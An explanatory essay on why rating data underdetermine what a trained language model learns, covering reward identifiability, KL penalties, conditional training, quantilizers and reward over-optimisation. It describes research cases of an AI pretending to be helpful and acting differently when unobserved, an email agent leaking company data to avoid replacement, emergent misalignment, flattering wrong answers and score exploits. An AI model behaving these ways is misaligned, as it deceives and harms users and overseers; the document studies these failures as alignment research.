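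The dataset was small, with 6,766 pairs for training, but its quality seems to have mattered more than its size. The team had three to five people judge each pair, averaged the three most similar judgements, and discarded pairs on which the annotators disagreed widely or had no clear preference. This raised agreement from 0.49 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect. Earlier 70-billion-parameter reward models trained on HH-RLHF, a dataset more than 20 times larger, did not exceed 60% on the difficult chat comparisons. The drawback of the filtering is that a reward model trained on the remaining pairs has no examples of questions on which careful people disagree, and will still give them a confident score.

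So few pairs were enough because the model could already identify the better response 84% of the time before it saw any of them (first row of the table). The ratings only had to improve a judgement it had learned in pretraining and earlier fine-tuning. Gwern's reward model, by contrast, started from the smallest GPT-2 and had to learn what makes a good tune almost entirely from a similar number of ratings.

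## What a set of ratings leaves undetermined

A large, error-free dataset of ratings can still fit several different ways of behaving. Suppose the user's guess at the answer is right in every training prompt for the toy assistant. A model that explains the correct answer and a model that explains why the user is right would then write the same responses and earn the same ratings. When a user guesses wrong, the first model writes response B and the second writes the flattering response C. The developer couldn't tell which model they had trained even with another million ratings on prompts with correct guesses.

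The general argument has four steps:

1. Ratings affect training only through the prompts and responses that have them. The training objective contains no term for any other prompt.
2. Several rules for choosing a response agree on all the rated samples and disagree elsewhere.
3. Rules that agree on the rated samples earn the same ratings there, so the ratings can't favour one over another.
4. Something else therefore settles which rule the model follows, such as what it learned in pretraining, the design of the network or the details of the training algorithm.

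Step 2 is always trivially true, because a rule that produces good answers to the rated prompts and gibberish everywhere else fits any dataset. Language models rarely learn such rules, so the argument matters only where two plausible rules disagree about something important. A learned reward model doesn't avoid the problem, since several reward functions can fit the same ratings equally well.

### A helpful model or one that pretends

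*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn et al., 2023) applies this argument to models trained for helpfulness. It treats a pretrained language model as a predictor of text, and fine-tuning as a way to specify what kind of text it should predict. Training on a helpfulness reward might select text by "a very helpful AI", text by "an AI pretending to be helpful", or helpful text by no particular kind of author. All three do equally well in training, but an AI that pretends might behave differently once it had reason to think nobody was checking.

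Some rewards leave less undetermined. If the reward is 1 when a picture contains a cat and 0 otherwise, maximising it means asking for pictures with cats. If people instead rate how beautiful a picture is, the model could learn to aim for beauty, for these raters' taste, or for what someone seeking their approval would produce. A developer can ask only for things that show up in the data. In conditional training, the good token is attached to text that a rater marked as good, so a developer who uses it is, strictly speaking, asking for text a rater would approve of.

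Hubinger and colleagues suggest making the condition as explicit as possible. A rater could estimate the probability that a response has a definite property, and the developer could use the logarithm of that estimate as the reward. With β = 1, the KL-regularised optimum is then the reference model conditioned on the property, as the rater judges it. They admit that the link between rewards and conditions is poorly understood in general, and they give no estimate of how likely the pretending AI is. They are also unsure whether a fine-tuned model is still a predictor. *Conditioning Predictive Models* opens by listing what a language model might be doing internally, from applying a loose collection of heuristics to seeking power by deception, and warns that we cannot rule out any behaviour elsewhere from the training task alone.

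### What the prior and the penalty can settle

In practice, the reference model largely determines which of the interpretations that fit the ratings is chosen. The same paper gives an example of how background knowledge changes an inference. Given that a man has left the San Francisco Bay Area, a model with little information about him may infer that he went home to his family, while a model with the information that he grew up there may infer that there was an earthquake.

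A KL penalty keeps the policy near this prior, and a small calculation shows how far that helps. Suppose the model behaves like a mixture of rules, where rule i has weight wᵢ at the start and earns an average rating rᵢ on the training prompts. If the penalty applies to the weights, the optimum has the same form as before:

new wᵢ = wᵢ·exp(rᵢ/β) / Z

Training does not change the relative weights of two rules with the same average rating. If the honest rule is 99 times as likely as the pretending one before training, it is still 99 times as likely afterwards, whatever the value of β and however many such ratings the developer collects. The penalty would also preserve a ratio that favored the pretending rule.

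Without a penalty, the ratio can shift for reasons unrelated to the ratings. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) analyses gradient ascent on the average reward r̄ of such a mixture. Up to a shared term, the logarithm of each weight grows at the rate wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄). If two rules tie for the best reward r*, the gap between their logarithms changes at the rate (w₁ − w₂)(r* − r̄). This rate is positive if rule 1 started with more weight, so the ratio of its weight to rule 2's keeps growing until the worse rules have disappeared.

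The team also built a language model that works like such a mixture by fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on 1,500 transcripts of two characters, Alice and Bob. Alice answers multiple-choice questions correctly when the prompt has the label A and refuses when it has the label B. Bob refuses under A and answers correctly under B. The fine-tuned model answered as each character about half the time. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers on prompts with label A then made it answer as Alice almost always. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on those prompts and fell from 40% to zero on prompts with label B, although the questions under the two labels were identical.

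The model hadn't lost the knowledge. Training rewarded Alice's correct answers, and her refusals appeared too because no reward had ever applied to them. The same thing happened with three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and in a version where one character reasoned in English and the other in Chinese. In another experiment, which labelled prompts with years, training on 2025 tasks left the model performing poorly on 2026 and 2027 tasks, and further training on the 2026 tasks didn't help with 2027. Barzdukas and colleagues call the set-up artificial because they planted the rules themselves. The results show that good ratings can select bad behaviour that nobody rated, but not how often ordinary models contain rules like Alice's.

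### Fine-tuning on ambiguous data

Developers can also shape the prior on purpose. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on different synthetic documents about how an assistant should behave. The first copy's documents attributed certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, to a liking for affordable things, and the second's attributed them to a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats, which expressed only the cheese preferences and so fitted either explanation. Each copy generalized according to the explanation in its documents. The first preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

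A more practical test placed models in the role of an email agent that discovers it may be replaced and can prevent this by doing harm, for example by leaking company data. Training on documents about the intended principles, followed by fine-tuning on simple conversations, reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on conversations that included written reasoning, without the documents, reduced the rates to 48% and 14%. With up to 80,000 conversations, this alternative caught up on Qwen3-32B, which suggests that a better prior and a larger dataset can partly substitute for each other.

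In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly in general. A set of subtly harmful medical answers fits the rule "give bad medical advice", but it also fits "be harmful". In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four such datasets and tried several ways to stop it from learning the broad rule. The datasets contain demonstrations without ratings, but a developer who filters rated samples also trains on demonstrations. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4o-mini judged misaligned, on general questions and on questions from the same field as the training data.

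| Training data | General: no defence | KL penalty | Selected extra data | Same field: no defence | KL penalty | Selected extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 51.6 | 25.7 | 52.8 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 22.7 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 51.7 | 35.8 | 52.4 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 16.8 | 6.6 | 18.2 |

The KL penalty removed at least 90% of the general misalignment, but it also reduced learning of the intended task by 31% to 62%, because it penalizes every departure from the reference model, including the intended ones. On an algebra task where the symbols for the four operations had swapped meanings, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy, while the model trained with the penalty scored at most 1%. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, a language that models rarely see in fine-tuning, so Kaczér and colleagues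 leave open how much it would hinder learning on realistic tasks. They also cite work by Soligo and colleagues in which a little further training without the penalty brought the general misalignment back.

The selected extra data worked better because the narrow rule and the broad rule disagree on those samples. The team scored ordinary question–answer pairs by how much less probable the answer was under deliberately misaligned models than under the original one, and mixed in the pairs with the largest gaps. Adding 5% more data of this kind suppressed the broad rule and left the narrow one intact. A developer with a limited budget for ratings could likewise spend it on prompts where two suspected rules would produce different responses, though this works only for rules that somebody has thought of.

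*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about why narrow data generalise so broadly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards, which suggests that the prior matters. Accidental features of the data matter too. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once. When the lengths matched, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

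### What the choice of samples specifies

The samples in a dataset can show what people want even when the ratings don't. Suppose people demonstrate how to tidy a room, and a program rates each run only by speed. None of the demonstrators knocks over a vase, because they all know that nobody likes broken vases. A model trained on these runs and asked for a fast one will probably leave the vases alone too, because breaking them would be unlike anything in its data.

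Suppose the rated runs are demonstrations that all avoid a vase, and the score is based on speed. A policy that imitates the runs will tend to avoid the vase too. A policy that searches freely for a high score lacks this protection, and if the quickest path runs through the vase, the score will favour that path. A reward model trained on the same runs wouldn't help, because its training data contains no broken vases. A KL penalty restores some of the protection if the reference model was trained on the demonstrations.

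This protection is weaker than it looks, however. If a few demonstrators broke vases and saved time by doing so, a request for fast runs makes breakage more common. If the model later trains on its own runs, broken vases can enter the data, and the model can come to treat breakage as normal. And if no demonstration shows a broken vase, the demonstrators may have avoided the vases, or the rooms may have contained none, in which case the model has learned nothing about them.

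### Learning from the wrong rewards

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) tested how much the choice of samples can achieve on its own. The team replaced the true rewards in logged data from simulated robots with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the true rewards multiplied by −1, and then trained five algorithms on the altered data. Two of them, ATAC and PSPI, have proven guarantees of pessimism, meaning that they assume the worst about actions whose consequences the data don't show. IQL and CQL are popular value-based methods, and the fifth is the Decision Transformer. The benchmarks were three running and hopping robots from the D4RL collection, with five datasets each, and 15 robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. The team trained about 16,000 agents in total.

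Many of the agents learned the task anyway. On several datasets for the hopper, a one-legged robot that has to move forward without falling, ATAC often did much better with wrong rewards than the policy that collected the data or a model that imitated the data. In a few cases, it beat the agent trained on the true rewards. The hopper also stayed upright for longer, although none of the wrong rewards encouraged this.

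The first part of the explanation is that a pessimistic algorithm treats leaving the data as the worst outcome, so it favours behaviour that can continue for a long time without reaching an unfamiliar state, which the researchers call the survival instinct. The second part is that the data have a positive bias. A hopper's run ends when it falls, so the long runs in the dataset are the good ones, and an agent has to learn to hop to remain in familiar states.

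A small grid world illustrates the mechanism. The agent should reach a key and avoid lava. Runs that touch lava stop early, while an agent that reaches the key can stay there forever. A pessimistic algorithm learned to reach the key with any of the three wrong rewards, while plain imitation failed. Li, Misra and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm in effect maximises whatever reward it receives, subject to staying within the behaviour the data covers. Errors in the reward do little harm if every policy that does well under this constraint also does well under the true reward.

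The cases where wrong rewards failed fit this explanation. Every run of HalfCheetah, the two-legged runner, lasts 1,000 steps, so length carries no information. Agents trained there with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation, and on a dataset that mixed mediocre and expert runs, they got worse as the rewards moved further from the true ones. Wrong rewards also hurt performance more on hopper and walker datasets collected from many policies, because there were more ways to stay within the data. A more varied dataset is usually an advantage, but it makes the result depend more on the ratings.

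For conditional training, plain imitation explains the result. The Decision Transformer was mostly insensitive to the rewards on the hopper and walker datasets where a run's length was strongly linked to its quality, and almost completely insensitive to them on the robot-arm tasks. When all rewards are zero, every run has the same return, so conditioning on that return just imitates the data. The researchers suggest that the method was so stable because it doesn't explicitly maximise returns. If so, its stability shows that the data were good enough to imitate.

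The team tested a case like the vase example. They took a benchmark in which certain actions are unsafe, deleted every step with a safety cost, and ran ATAC and PSPI on the rest without any safety rule. The agents did about as well as the best specialised method for each task and mostly kept safety costs low, except in one group of tasks. The researchers call these results preliminary.

They also warn that if the dataset is biased towards behaviour the user doesn't want, even correct rewards may not produce the right behaviour. For example, an agent trained on logs of prejudiced decisions may reproduce the prejudice, and relabelling the decisions with fairer rewards won't easily remove it.

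### From robots to text

These experiments did not use language models, and the toy case shows why the result may not carry over to them. If the ratings are random, the good token contains no information, and an ideal conditionally trained model responds as the reference model does, with 70% correct answers. If the ratings are reversed, the model responds to the good token as it used to respond to the bad one, with 59% correct answers and 39% refusals. All four kinds of response are in the data, so staying within the data rules out none of them. If the developer had deleted C and D beforehand, an ideal model would give only correct answers whatever the ratings were.

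A language-model dataset would therefore need a positive bias of its own. Curated demonstrations may have one, since their writers have already left out most unwanted text. A developer could then avoid collecting bad samples, and Li, Misra and colleagues mention learning not to write hateful speech without first collecting any. However, in pretraining experiments by Maini's team, models that had seen only the safest text were easier to misuse after fine-tuning, which is a reason for caution.

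The survival instinct also depends on better behavior making runs last longer. A single chat response ends whether it is good or bad. Agent runs are closer to the robot tasks, and if the software stops a run whenever the agent crashes a program, long runs will tend to be the competent ones. But if runs end as soon as the agent succeeds, the long ones are those in which it got lost. The algorithm also has to look ahead, because an action that is common in the data can still lead, some steps later, to a state that the data don't cover. Imitation and conditional training choose common actions without checking for this.

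A direct test would be to train language models on the same text with true, constant, random and reversed ratings, and compare them with a model fine-tuned on the text alone. The robot study proposes scoring such a test by the estimated positive bias, J*/(J* − J_min), where J* is the best achievable return and J_min is the lowest true return among agents trained on the three wrong rewards. For J* = 100, a J_min of 80 gives a bias of 5, and a J_min of zero gives a bias of 1. A high value would mean that the choice of samples, not the ratings, accounts for most of the model's good behaviour.

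### Rewards that no data can tell apart

Even unlimited ratings may not determine the reward behind them. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies which changes to a reward leave each kind of data unchanged, and which of those changes can affect the resulting policy. A reward is partially identifiable if the data narrow it down to a set of candidates but can't single one out. This ambiguity is harmless if every candidate leads to the same policy.

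Several changes leave the best policy as it was:

- **Scaling.** Multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes nothing.
- **Potential shaping.** Give each state s a number Φ(s), with Φ = 0 at the end of the task, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Here γ is the discount, a factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9 and Φ = 10 only at a halfway point, the step into it gains 9 and the step out of it loses 10. The loss comes one step later, so it counts as 9, and the changes cancel.
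- **Redistribution.** If a web search finds the right page half the time, a reward of 1 for searching has the same average as a reward of 2 for finding the page and 0 for missing it.
- **Masking.** Rewards for moves that can never happen may take any value.

The full set of reward functions with the same best policy is larger, because that policy depends only on which actions are best. In the toy case, raising A's reward from 0.5 to 0.89 would leave B and C as the best actions. The same change would shift the KL-regularised optimum towards A, and scaling the rewards would have the same effect as changing β. For single responses, this optimum stays the same only if the rewards change by a constant for each prompt, which cancels out in DPO.

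Exact scores for whole runs determine the reward up to shaping and masking. Rankings contain less information, although noise can make comparisons more informative. If raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, how often they pick the worse run shows how close the two runs are in reward. Raters who never made mistakes would reveal only the order, which may not show which choice is better on average when results depend on luck. In the earlier example, careful answers always earned a 4, while risky ones earned mostly 1s and an occasional 5. If the best result were worth 20 instead of 5, the three results would rank the same, but the risky answers would average 4.8 and become the better choice.

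A harmless ambiguity can become harmful when conditions change. In the search example, rewards of 100 for finding the page and −98 for missing it also average 1. If a better search engine always finds the page, searching is worth 1, 2 or 100, depending on which of the three rewards is used. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when actions have different consequences in a new environment, a reward that fitted the old environment perfectly can give those actions any value. Ratings from several environments would reduce the ambiguity. The theorems assume unlimited data and raters who behave exactly as modelled, so real datasets leave more undetermined.

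### What an average hides

The theorems also assume a single true reward. When raters want different things, averaging their ratings loses information that more ratings of the same kind can't restore. For example, the 50% approval for response A in the toy case could come from raters who each approve of it half the time, or from two groups with different tastes. Half the raters might like brevity, always approving of A and approving of B 80% of the time, while the other half want reasons, always approving of B and never of A. The averages would still be 50% for A and 90% for B.

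The best policy depends on whether all raters are alike or fall into two groups. If they are alike, writing B for everyone is the best policy and earns 90% approval. If there are two groups, a model that wrote A for one and B for the other would earn 100%. Collecting a second opinion on each response wouldn't distinguish the cases, because two randomly chosen raters agree about A half the time in both. The developer has to know which ratings came from the same person, because a rater from the divided population gives every type A response the same rating, while one from the uniform population approves some and rejects others.

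Pooling comparisons can completely hide disagreement among raters. Suppose a third of the raters rank a short answer first, a detailed one second and a friendly one third. Another third prefer detailed, then friendly, then short, and the rest prefer friendly, then short, then detailed. Different two-thirds majorities then prefer short to detailed, detailed to friendly, and friendly to short. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on equal numbers of each comparison would give all three answers the same score, just as it would if no rater had a preference.

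Coarser ratings lose more information. If an answer counts as good when more than half of the raters approve of it, answers with 51% and 99% approval get the same label. On a five-point scale, an answer averages 4.8 if 80% of raters give it a 5 and the rest give it a 4, but also if 95% give it a 5 and the remaining 5%, who may have found it offensive or dangerous, give it a 1. A dataset that keeps each individual rating, with an anonymous code for the rater, preserves these differences and lets a developer condition the model on a group of raters as well as on a rating.

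## Is asking for a high rating safer than maximising it?

If raters reward the wrong thing, training a model harder to maximise their ratings makes it do more of the wrong thing. Some AI safety researchers have concluded that it is safer to ask a model for output that would be rated highly than to train it to get the highest rating it can. They compare this to making a picture of a cat. Adjusting the pixels to maximise a classifier's confidence that the picture shows a cat produces a jumble of whiskers and fur. Asking an image generator for a picture that people would caption "cat" produces an ordinary cat, because the generator has also learned what pictures normally look like.

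For language models, the argument is that a conditioned model stays close to its data. It rarely invents strategies that the data don't contain, including ways to fool raters, and it tends to follow unwritten rules that the score leaves out, as in the vase example. It also keeps more variety, which helps a person who wants to choose among several drafts. Reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty removes almost every difference that affects the score, whereas a conditioned model still writes the full range of responses that earned the requested rating. A developer can also request a rating that honest work often earns, so that most samples with that rating are honest.

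The same researchers acknowledge that this approach has drawbacks. A model that imitates its data can't do much better than the best samples in it. Learning to predict text at every rating is also harder than learning to write only good text, so performance tends to be lower. Staying close to the data may not help either, because an unfamiliar prompt can lead to unfamiliar output, and a deceptive answer may differ from an honest one by only a few words.

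### What counts as a high rating

Developers can ask for a high rating in several ways, and some push the model much harder than others. The mildest is to ask for a fixed rating, such as 4 out of 5. The request stays the same even if the model later trains on its own outputs, so nothing pushes the model beyond that rating.

A developer can instead ask for a percentile, such as the top 5% of the ratings seen so far. This makes the model a quantilizer, an idea that Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed as an alternative to maximisation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), announcing her work, gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) defines a q-quantilizer as an agent that ranks everything a baseline might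 do by score, then samples from the best fraction q, keeping the baseline's relative probabilities. With q = 1 it imitates the baseline, and as q approaches zero it picks the best action the baseline would take.

The most aggressive option is to weight responses by exp(r/β). A conditionally trained model can do this if the software first draws a target rating, with probability proportional to the rating's frequency in the data times exp(r/β), and then puts that rating in the prompt. When every response has only one possible rating, the result is exactly the KL-regularised optimum, so conditional training can reproduce both the policy that reinforcement learning aims for and the faults of that policy.

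The last two options differ most in how they treat extreme scores. Suppose ordinary responses score between 0 and 1, and one response in a million exploits a flaw in the scorer and gets a 3. Asking for the top 5% raises the exploit's frequency to at most 20 in a million, even if it scored 3,000. Exponential weighting with β = 0.1 gives the exploit at least 485 million times the weight of any ordinary response, so it makes up more than 99% of the output. A rating scale that ends at 1 would prevent this.

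### The cap on any output's gain

The limit of 20 times follows from a short proof. Let P be the probability that a response to a given prompt gets a good rating under the reference model. By the Bayes formula for the good token,

π(y|x,good) = π0(y|x)·P(good|x,y) / P ≤ π0(y|x) / P

because P(good|x,y) can't exceed 1. Conditioning on an event of probability P therefore makes any output at most 1/P times as likely. Adding up the inequality over many outputs gives the same limit for any group of outputs, and for the average of any cost that is never negative. For a q-quantilizer, the cap is 1/q.

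In the toy case, P is 0.54, so the cap is 1.85. The flattering wrong answer C becomes 1.67 times as likely, rising from 10% to 17%. It would reach the cap only if raters always marked it good. Picking the best of n samples also has a cap, a factor of n, because an output can't be picked unless it is sampled, which happens with probability at most n·π0(y|x).

A limit on the KL divergence protects less against rare outputs than conditioning does, because the divergence is an average over outputs. Conditioning on an event of probability 0.54 multiplies the probability of any output by at most 1/0.54, so a one-in-a-million output can rise only to 1.85 in a million. The divergence from the reference model is then at most log(1/0.54), or 0.62. Another policy could stay within that same limit and produce the one-in-a-million output about 6% of the time.

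The cap is relative, so any disaster that the reference model can cause remains possible. If one response in 100,000 is disastrous, a million responses contain ten disasters on average before conditioning and up to 18.5 after it. The cap also depends on the prompt. If only 1% of responses to a hard question get a good rating, the good token can make a particular response 100 times as likely.

The essay *Quantilizers and Generative Models* questions whether developers have a baseline they can trust. A model asked to write as a good and extremely capable person may write as someone who only believes they are good. Asking for the best of many samples favours more capable authors, including unlikely ones such as a deceptive AI pretending to be a biologist. The essay concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its baseline to the extent that it is more powerful. A commenter accepts this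 but says the relevant comparison is with systems that don't imitate at all.

### Conditioning again and again

The cap applies to one round of conditioning and is relative to the original reference model. If the model trains on its own good outputs and the same raters mark the new ones, each round multiplies every response's probability by its chance of a good rating again. The table shows the toy case after several rounds, with the KL-regularised optimum for comparison.

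| Policy | C: flattering, wrong | Correct answers | Chance of a good rating | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10% | 70% | 54% | – |
| One round | 17% | 80% | 69% | 1.85 |
| Two rounds | 22% | 78% | 76% | 2.70 |
| Three rounds | 26% | 74% | 81% | 3.55 |
| Five rounds | 31% | 69% | 87% | 5.19 |
| Limit of many rounds | 33% | 67% | 90% | none |
| KL optimum, r = chance of a good rating, β = 0.1 | 32% | 68% | 89% | – |

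After five rounds, the model gives fewer correct answers than before training, although its ratings have risen throughout. Repeated conditioning approaches the same mixture of B and C as reinforcement learning with a small β. This supports the view, which even some advocates of conditioning accept, that the highest-scoring policies are themselves the problem, whichever method finds them.

One round of conditioning looks much safer than the KL optimum in the last row, but it also gets far fewer good ratings. A fairer comparison sets β to 0.5, where the KL optimum gets good ratings 68% of the time, almost the same as one round. C then makes up 18% of the KL optimum's output, compared with 17% after the good token. In this toy case, almost all the protection against flattery comes from accepting fewer good ratings, and the choice of method makes little difference.

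A percentile target becomes more demanding as the model improves. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* sees this as a possible advantage, because the developer can ask for fairly good work and let that standard rise with training, rather than ask at once for the work of the world's best biologist. But the limit on how much one round of training can amplify an exploit compounds over repeated rounds. Suppose an exploit starts as one in a million outputs and always gets the highest score, and the model trains each time on the top 5% of its latest outputs. Each round can multiply the exploit's share by up to 20, so it can reach 20 in a million after one round, 0.8% after three, 16% after four and 100% after five.

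Supporters of this kind of training expect bad behaviour to spread slowly enough for people to intervene. In this example, a check of 500 outputs per round has an 18% chance of catching the exploit in the second round and a 98% chance in the third, two rounds before it takes over. But the check works only if the inspectors recognise the exploit, and the raters in the toy case would approve of C whenever it fooled them. Another suggestion is to keep some of the original human data in every round. If half the data are original, the exploit takes over in the sixth round instead of the fifth.

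### Which mistakes the cap limits

Carey shows when a cap on probabilities guarantees something about performance. He splits true performance into an explicit reward U, which the agent can see, and an implicit reward I, which covers everything the designer left out. He also assumes that the baseline is tolerable, meaning that its average implicit reward is at least −k.

If the implicit reward is never positive, −I is a hidden cost that is never negative, and the cap limits its average to k/q. The quantilizer's true performance is then at least

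(average of U under the quantilizer) − k/q

Suppose each flattering wrong answer in the toy case has a hidden cost of 1. The reference model's average cost is then 0.1, so the average cost after the good token can be at most 0.1/0.54, or about 0.185. The actual average is 0.167. Taylor proved that, for hidden costs of this kind, no other way of choosing actions offers a better guarantee than a quantilizer with a suitable q.

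Hidden benefits weaken the guarantee because they can cancel out hidden costs in the baseline's average. Suppose 10% of responses have a hidden cost of 100 and another 10% have a hidden benefit of 100. The average is zero, so the baseline looks harmless. But if the costly responses have the highest scores, a 0.1-quantilizer chooses only those. If hidden benefits and losses are both unlimited, only plain imitation has any guarantee. If only the benefits are unlimited, either imitation or full optimisation gives the best guarantee.

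*When to use quantilization* treats unlimited hidden gains and losses as the most realistic of these assumptions for a fully autonomous system whose actions can have large and distant effects. For narrower tasks, a quantilizer might be useful if people have put everything important into either the score or the demonstrations, and if doing somewhat better than a person is enough. The essay also warns about agents that maximise the score plus a bonus for actions that are common in the demonstrations. These agents usually settle on one action, so there is no limit to how much they can lose if that action is a bad one. A KL-regularised policy doesn't have quite this weakness, because its penalty rewards spreading probability over several responses, but how far it can favour one response still depends on the size of the rewards.

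*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies a related agent that visits every state, records the reward it observes in each, and then picks at random among the states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. This works well if false high rewards are rare compared with real ones. They are not rare in the toy case, because C makes up a third of the reference model's outputs that have a 90% chance of approval.

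Carey also tested quantilization on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. For each task, he trained networks to imitate the best-scoring fraction of human demonstrations, which amounts to filtering. He compared these networks with one that imitated all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learning agent.

| Task | Demonstrations | Flawed score | What the reinforcement learner did | Quantilizers against imitation |
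|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a car out of a valley | 901 | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of finishing | Somewhat worse |
| Make a one-legged robot hop forward | 3,835 | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at q = 0.01, otherwise similar |
| Play pinball without trapping the ball | 380 | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

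In all three tasks, the quantilizers did better than the reinforcement learner on the true objective, as the argument for conditioning predicts. But plain imitation also did better than the reinforcement learner, and it beat the quantilizers in two of the tasks. The theory gave a guarantee only in pinball, where trapping the ball can only lower the true score. A shortage of data may partly explain the quantilizers' results. The top 1% of 380 games is about four games, far too few to learn pinball from, while the top 1% of the hopping data is about 38 runs.

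### Likely steps that make an unlikely whole

Conditioning each step of a task separately can produce a very unusual result from steps that are each fairly normal. If every step has its own good token and a good rating has a probability of 0.54 each time, conditioning can make a particular ten-step sequence at most 1.85 to the tenth power, or about 474, times as likely. Korbak's team trained its toxicity models with a good token in front of only the safest 5% or so of sentences, so those models could in principle make a particular sequence of three sentences about 8,000 times as likely.

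A single token that describes the whole response avoids this. The cap of 1.85 then applies to the whole response, however long it is, to the extent that the model has learned the right probabilities. An agent that asks for a high rating in every turn of a long task loses this protection, because its earlier outputs shape later prompts.

Another objection is that a quantilizer can still select strongly enough to find a dangerous plan. Choosing the best of 1,024 strategies takes ten bits of information, so a quantilizer with q = 1/1,024 is about as effective as a perfect optimiser that can output only ten bits. If ten bits are enough for a dangerous plan, randomising among the top plans doesn't help. But the risk also depends on the baseline that the system selects from. A powerful system that may only choose among four actions a person might have taken is much less worrying than one that can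 write any short program. In the toy case, using the good token applies less than one bit of selection.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* raises the opposite objection, that such a small amount of selection isn't worth the computation. Selecting ten bits by brute force means generating about a thousand responses and keeping one, and it might be better to use that computation to run a larger model. Conditional training does the work of selection during training, so the finished model needs to generate only one response.

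### Setting q from the error in the ratings

A developer using a quantilizer must still choose how small to make q. One proposal is to derive q from a generalisation bound, which is an upper limit on a learned model's average error on new examples from the same source as its training data. The developer can estimate this limit by testing the model on examples held back from training.

In the simplest version, U is the score, V is the true value, and the average gap between them is at most k on the baseline's outputs. The gap is never negative, so the cap limits its average to k/q after quantilizing. The average of V is then at least the average of U minus k/q, and the developer picks the q that maximises this lower bound. A smaller q raises the average of U but also increases the possible error, k/q.

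In the toy case, let U be each response's chance of a good rating. The best choice of q then depends on k as follows:

| Average error k | Best q | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.12 | 0.3 | Only B and C |
| 0.12 to 0.44 | 0.8 | Everything except refusals |
| Above 0.44 | 1 | Same as the reference model |

If C is really worth 0 and the other scores are right, the true error is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the rule gives q = 0.3. The true value is then exactly the guaranteed minimum of 0.6, compared with 0.45 for the reference model. But a third of the answers are flattering and wrong, the highest share that any number of rounds of conditioning could produce. The rule weighs total benefit against total error and doesn't protect against a particular kind of bad answer.

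The full proposal uses a learned probability distribution over the possible true values and a bound on how well that distribution predicts them. It then looks for the policy with the best worst-case value. That policy is often a quantilizer, but sometimes it also leaves out the very top of the ranking, where a high score is more likely to be an error.

Critics reply that this limits the damage from a flawed score without removing it, and that developers will always be tempted to make q a little smaller for better results. The method's proposer hopes that developers will be less tempted to change a q derived from theory than one chosen by hand, but acknowledges that a quantilizer might still build a successor that maximises. The method is also hard to apply to long plans, because it requires splitting the distribution over whole plans into a distribution for each step, and exact ways of doing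 that may be rare.

Proven bounds on a neural network's error tend to be loose. The proposal cites a bound of about 16% for a classifier of handwritten digits whose actual error is about 1.8%. An equally loose bound would raise the toy case's 0.09 to 0.8 and rule out any selection. Testing on held-back examples gives tighter estimates, but those examples need better judgements than the ratings. If the same raters judge them, they will approve of C again, and the measured error will be close to zero.

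### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Experiments with learned reward models show what happens when training pushes a flawed score too far. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used one reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained a second one on its labels. They then optimised against the second model, either with reinforcement learning or by picking the best of n samples, and tracked the score from the first. For reinforcement learning, they described the true score by the formula

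R(d) = d·(a − b·log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The true score rises until d reaches exp(a/b − 1) and then falls, even if the learned reward keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

Methods like DPO have no separate reward model to exploit, but they over-optimise too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

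With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. With a weak KL constraint, most models performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. Gao's formula fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

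The usual training statistics didn't predict the decline. For DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy in ranking pairs of responses was almost unrelated to the quality of the model's summaries. Correcting for length, which models often over-optimise, changed the trade-off between win rate and divergence but didn't prevent the decline.

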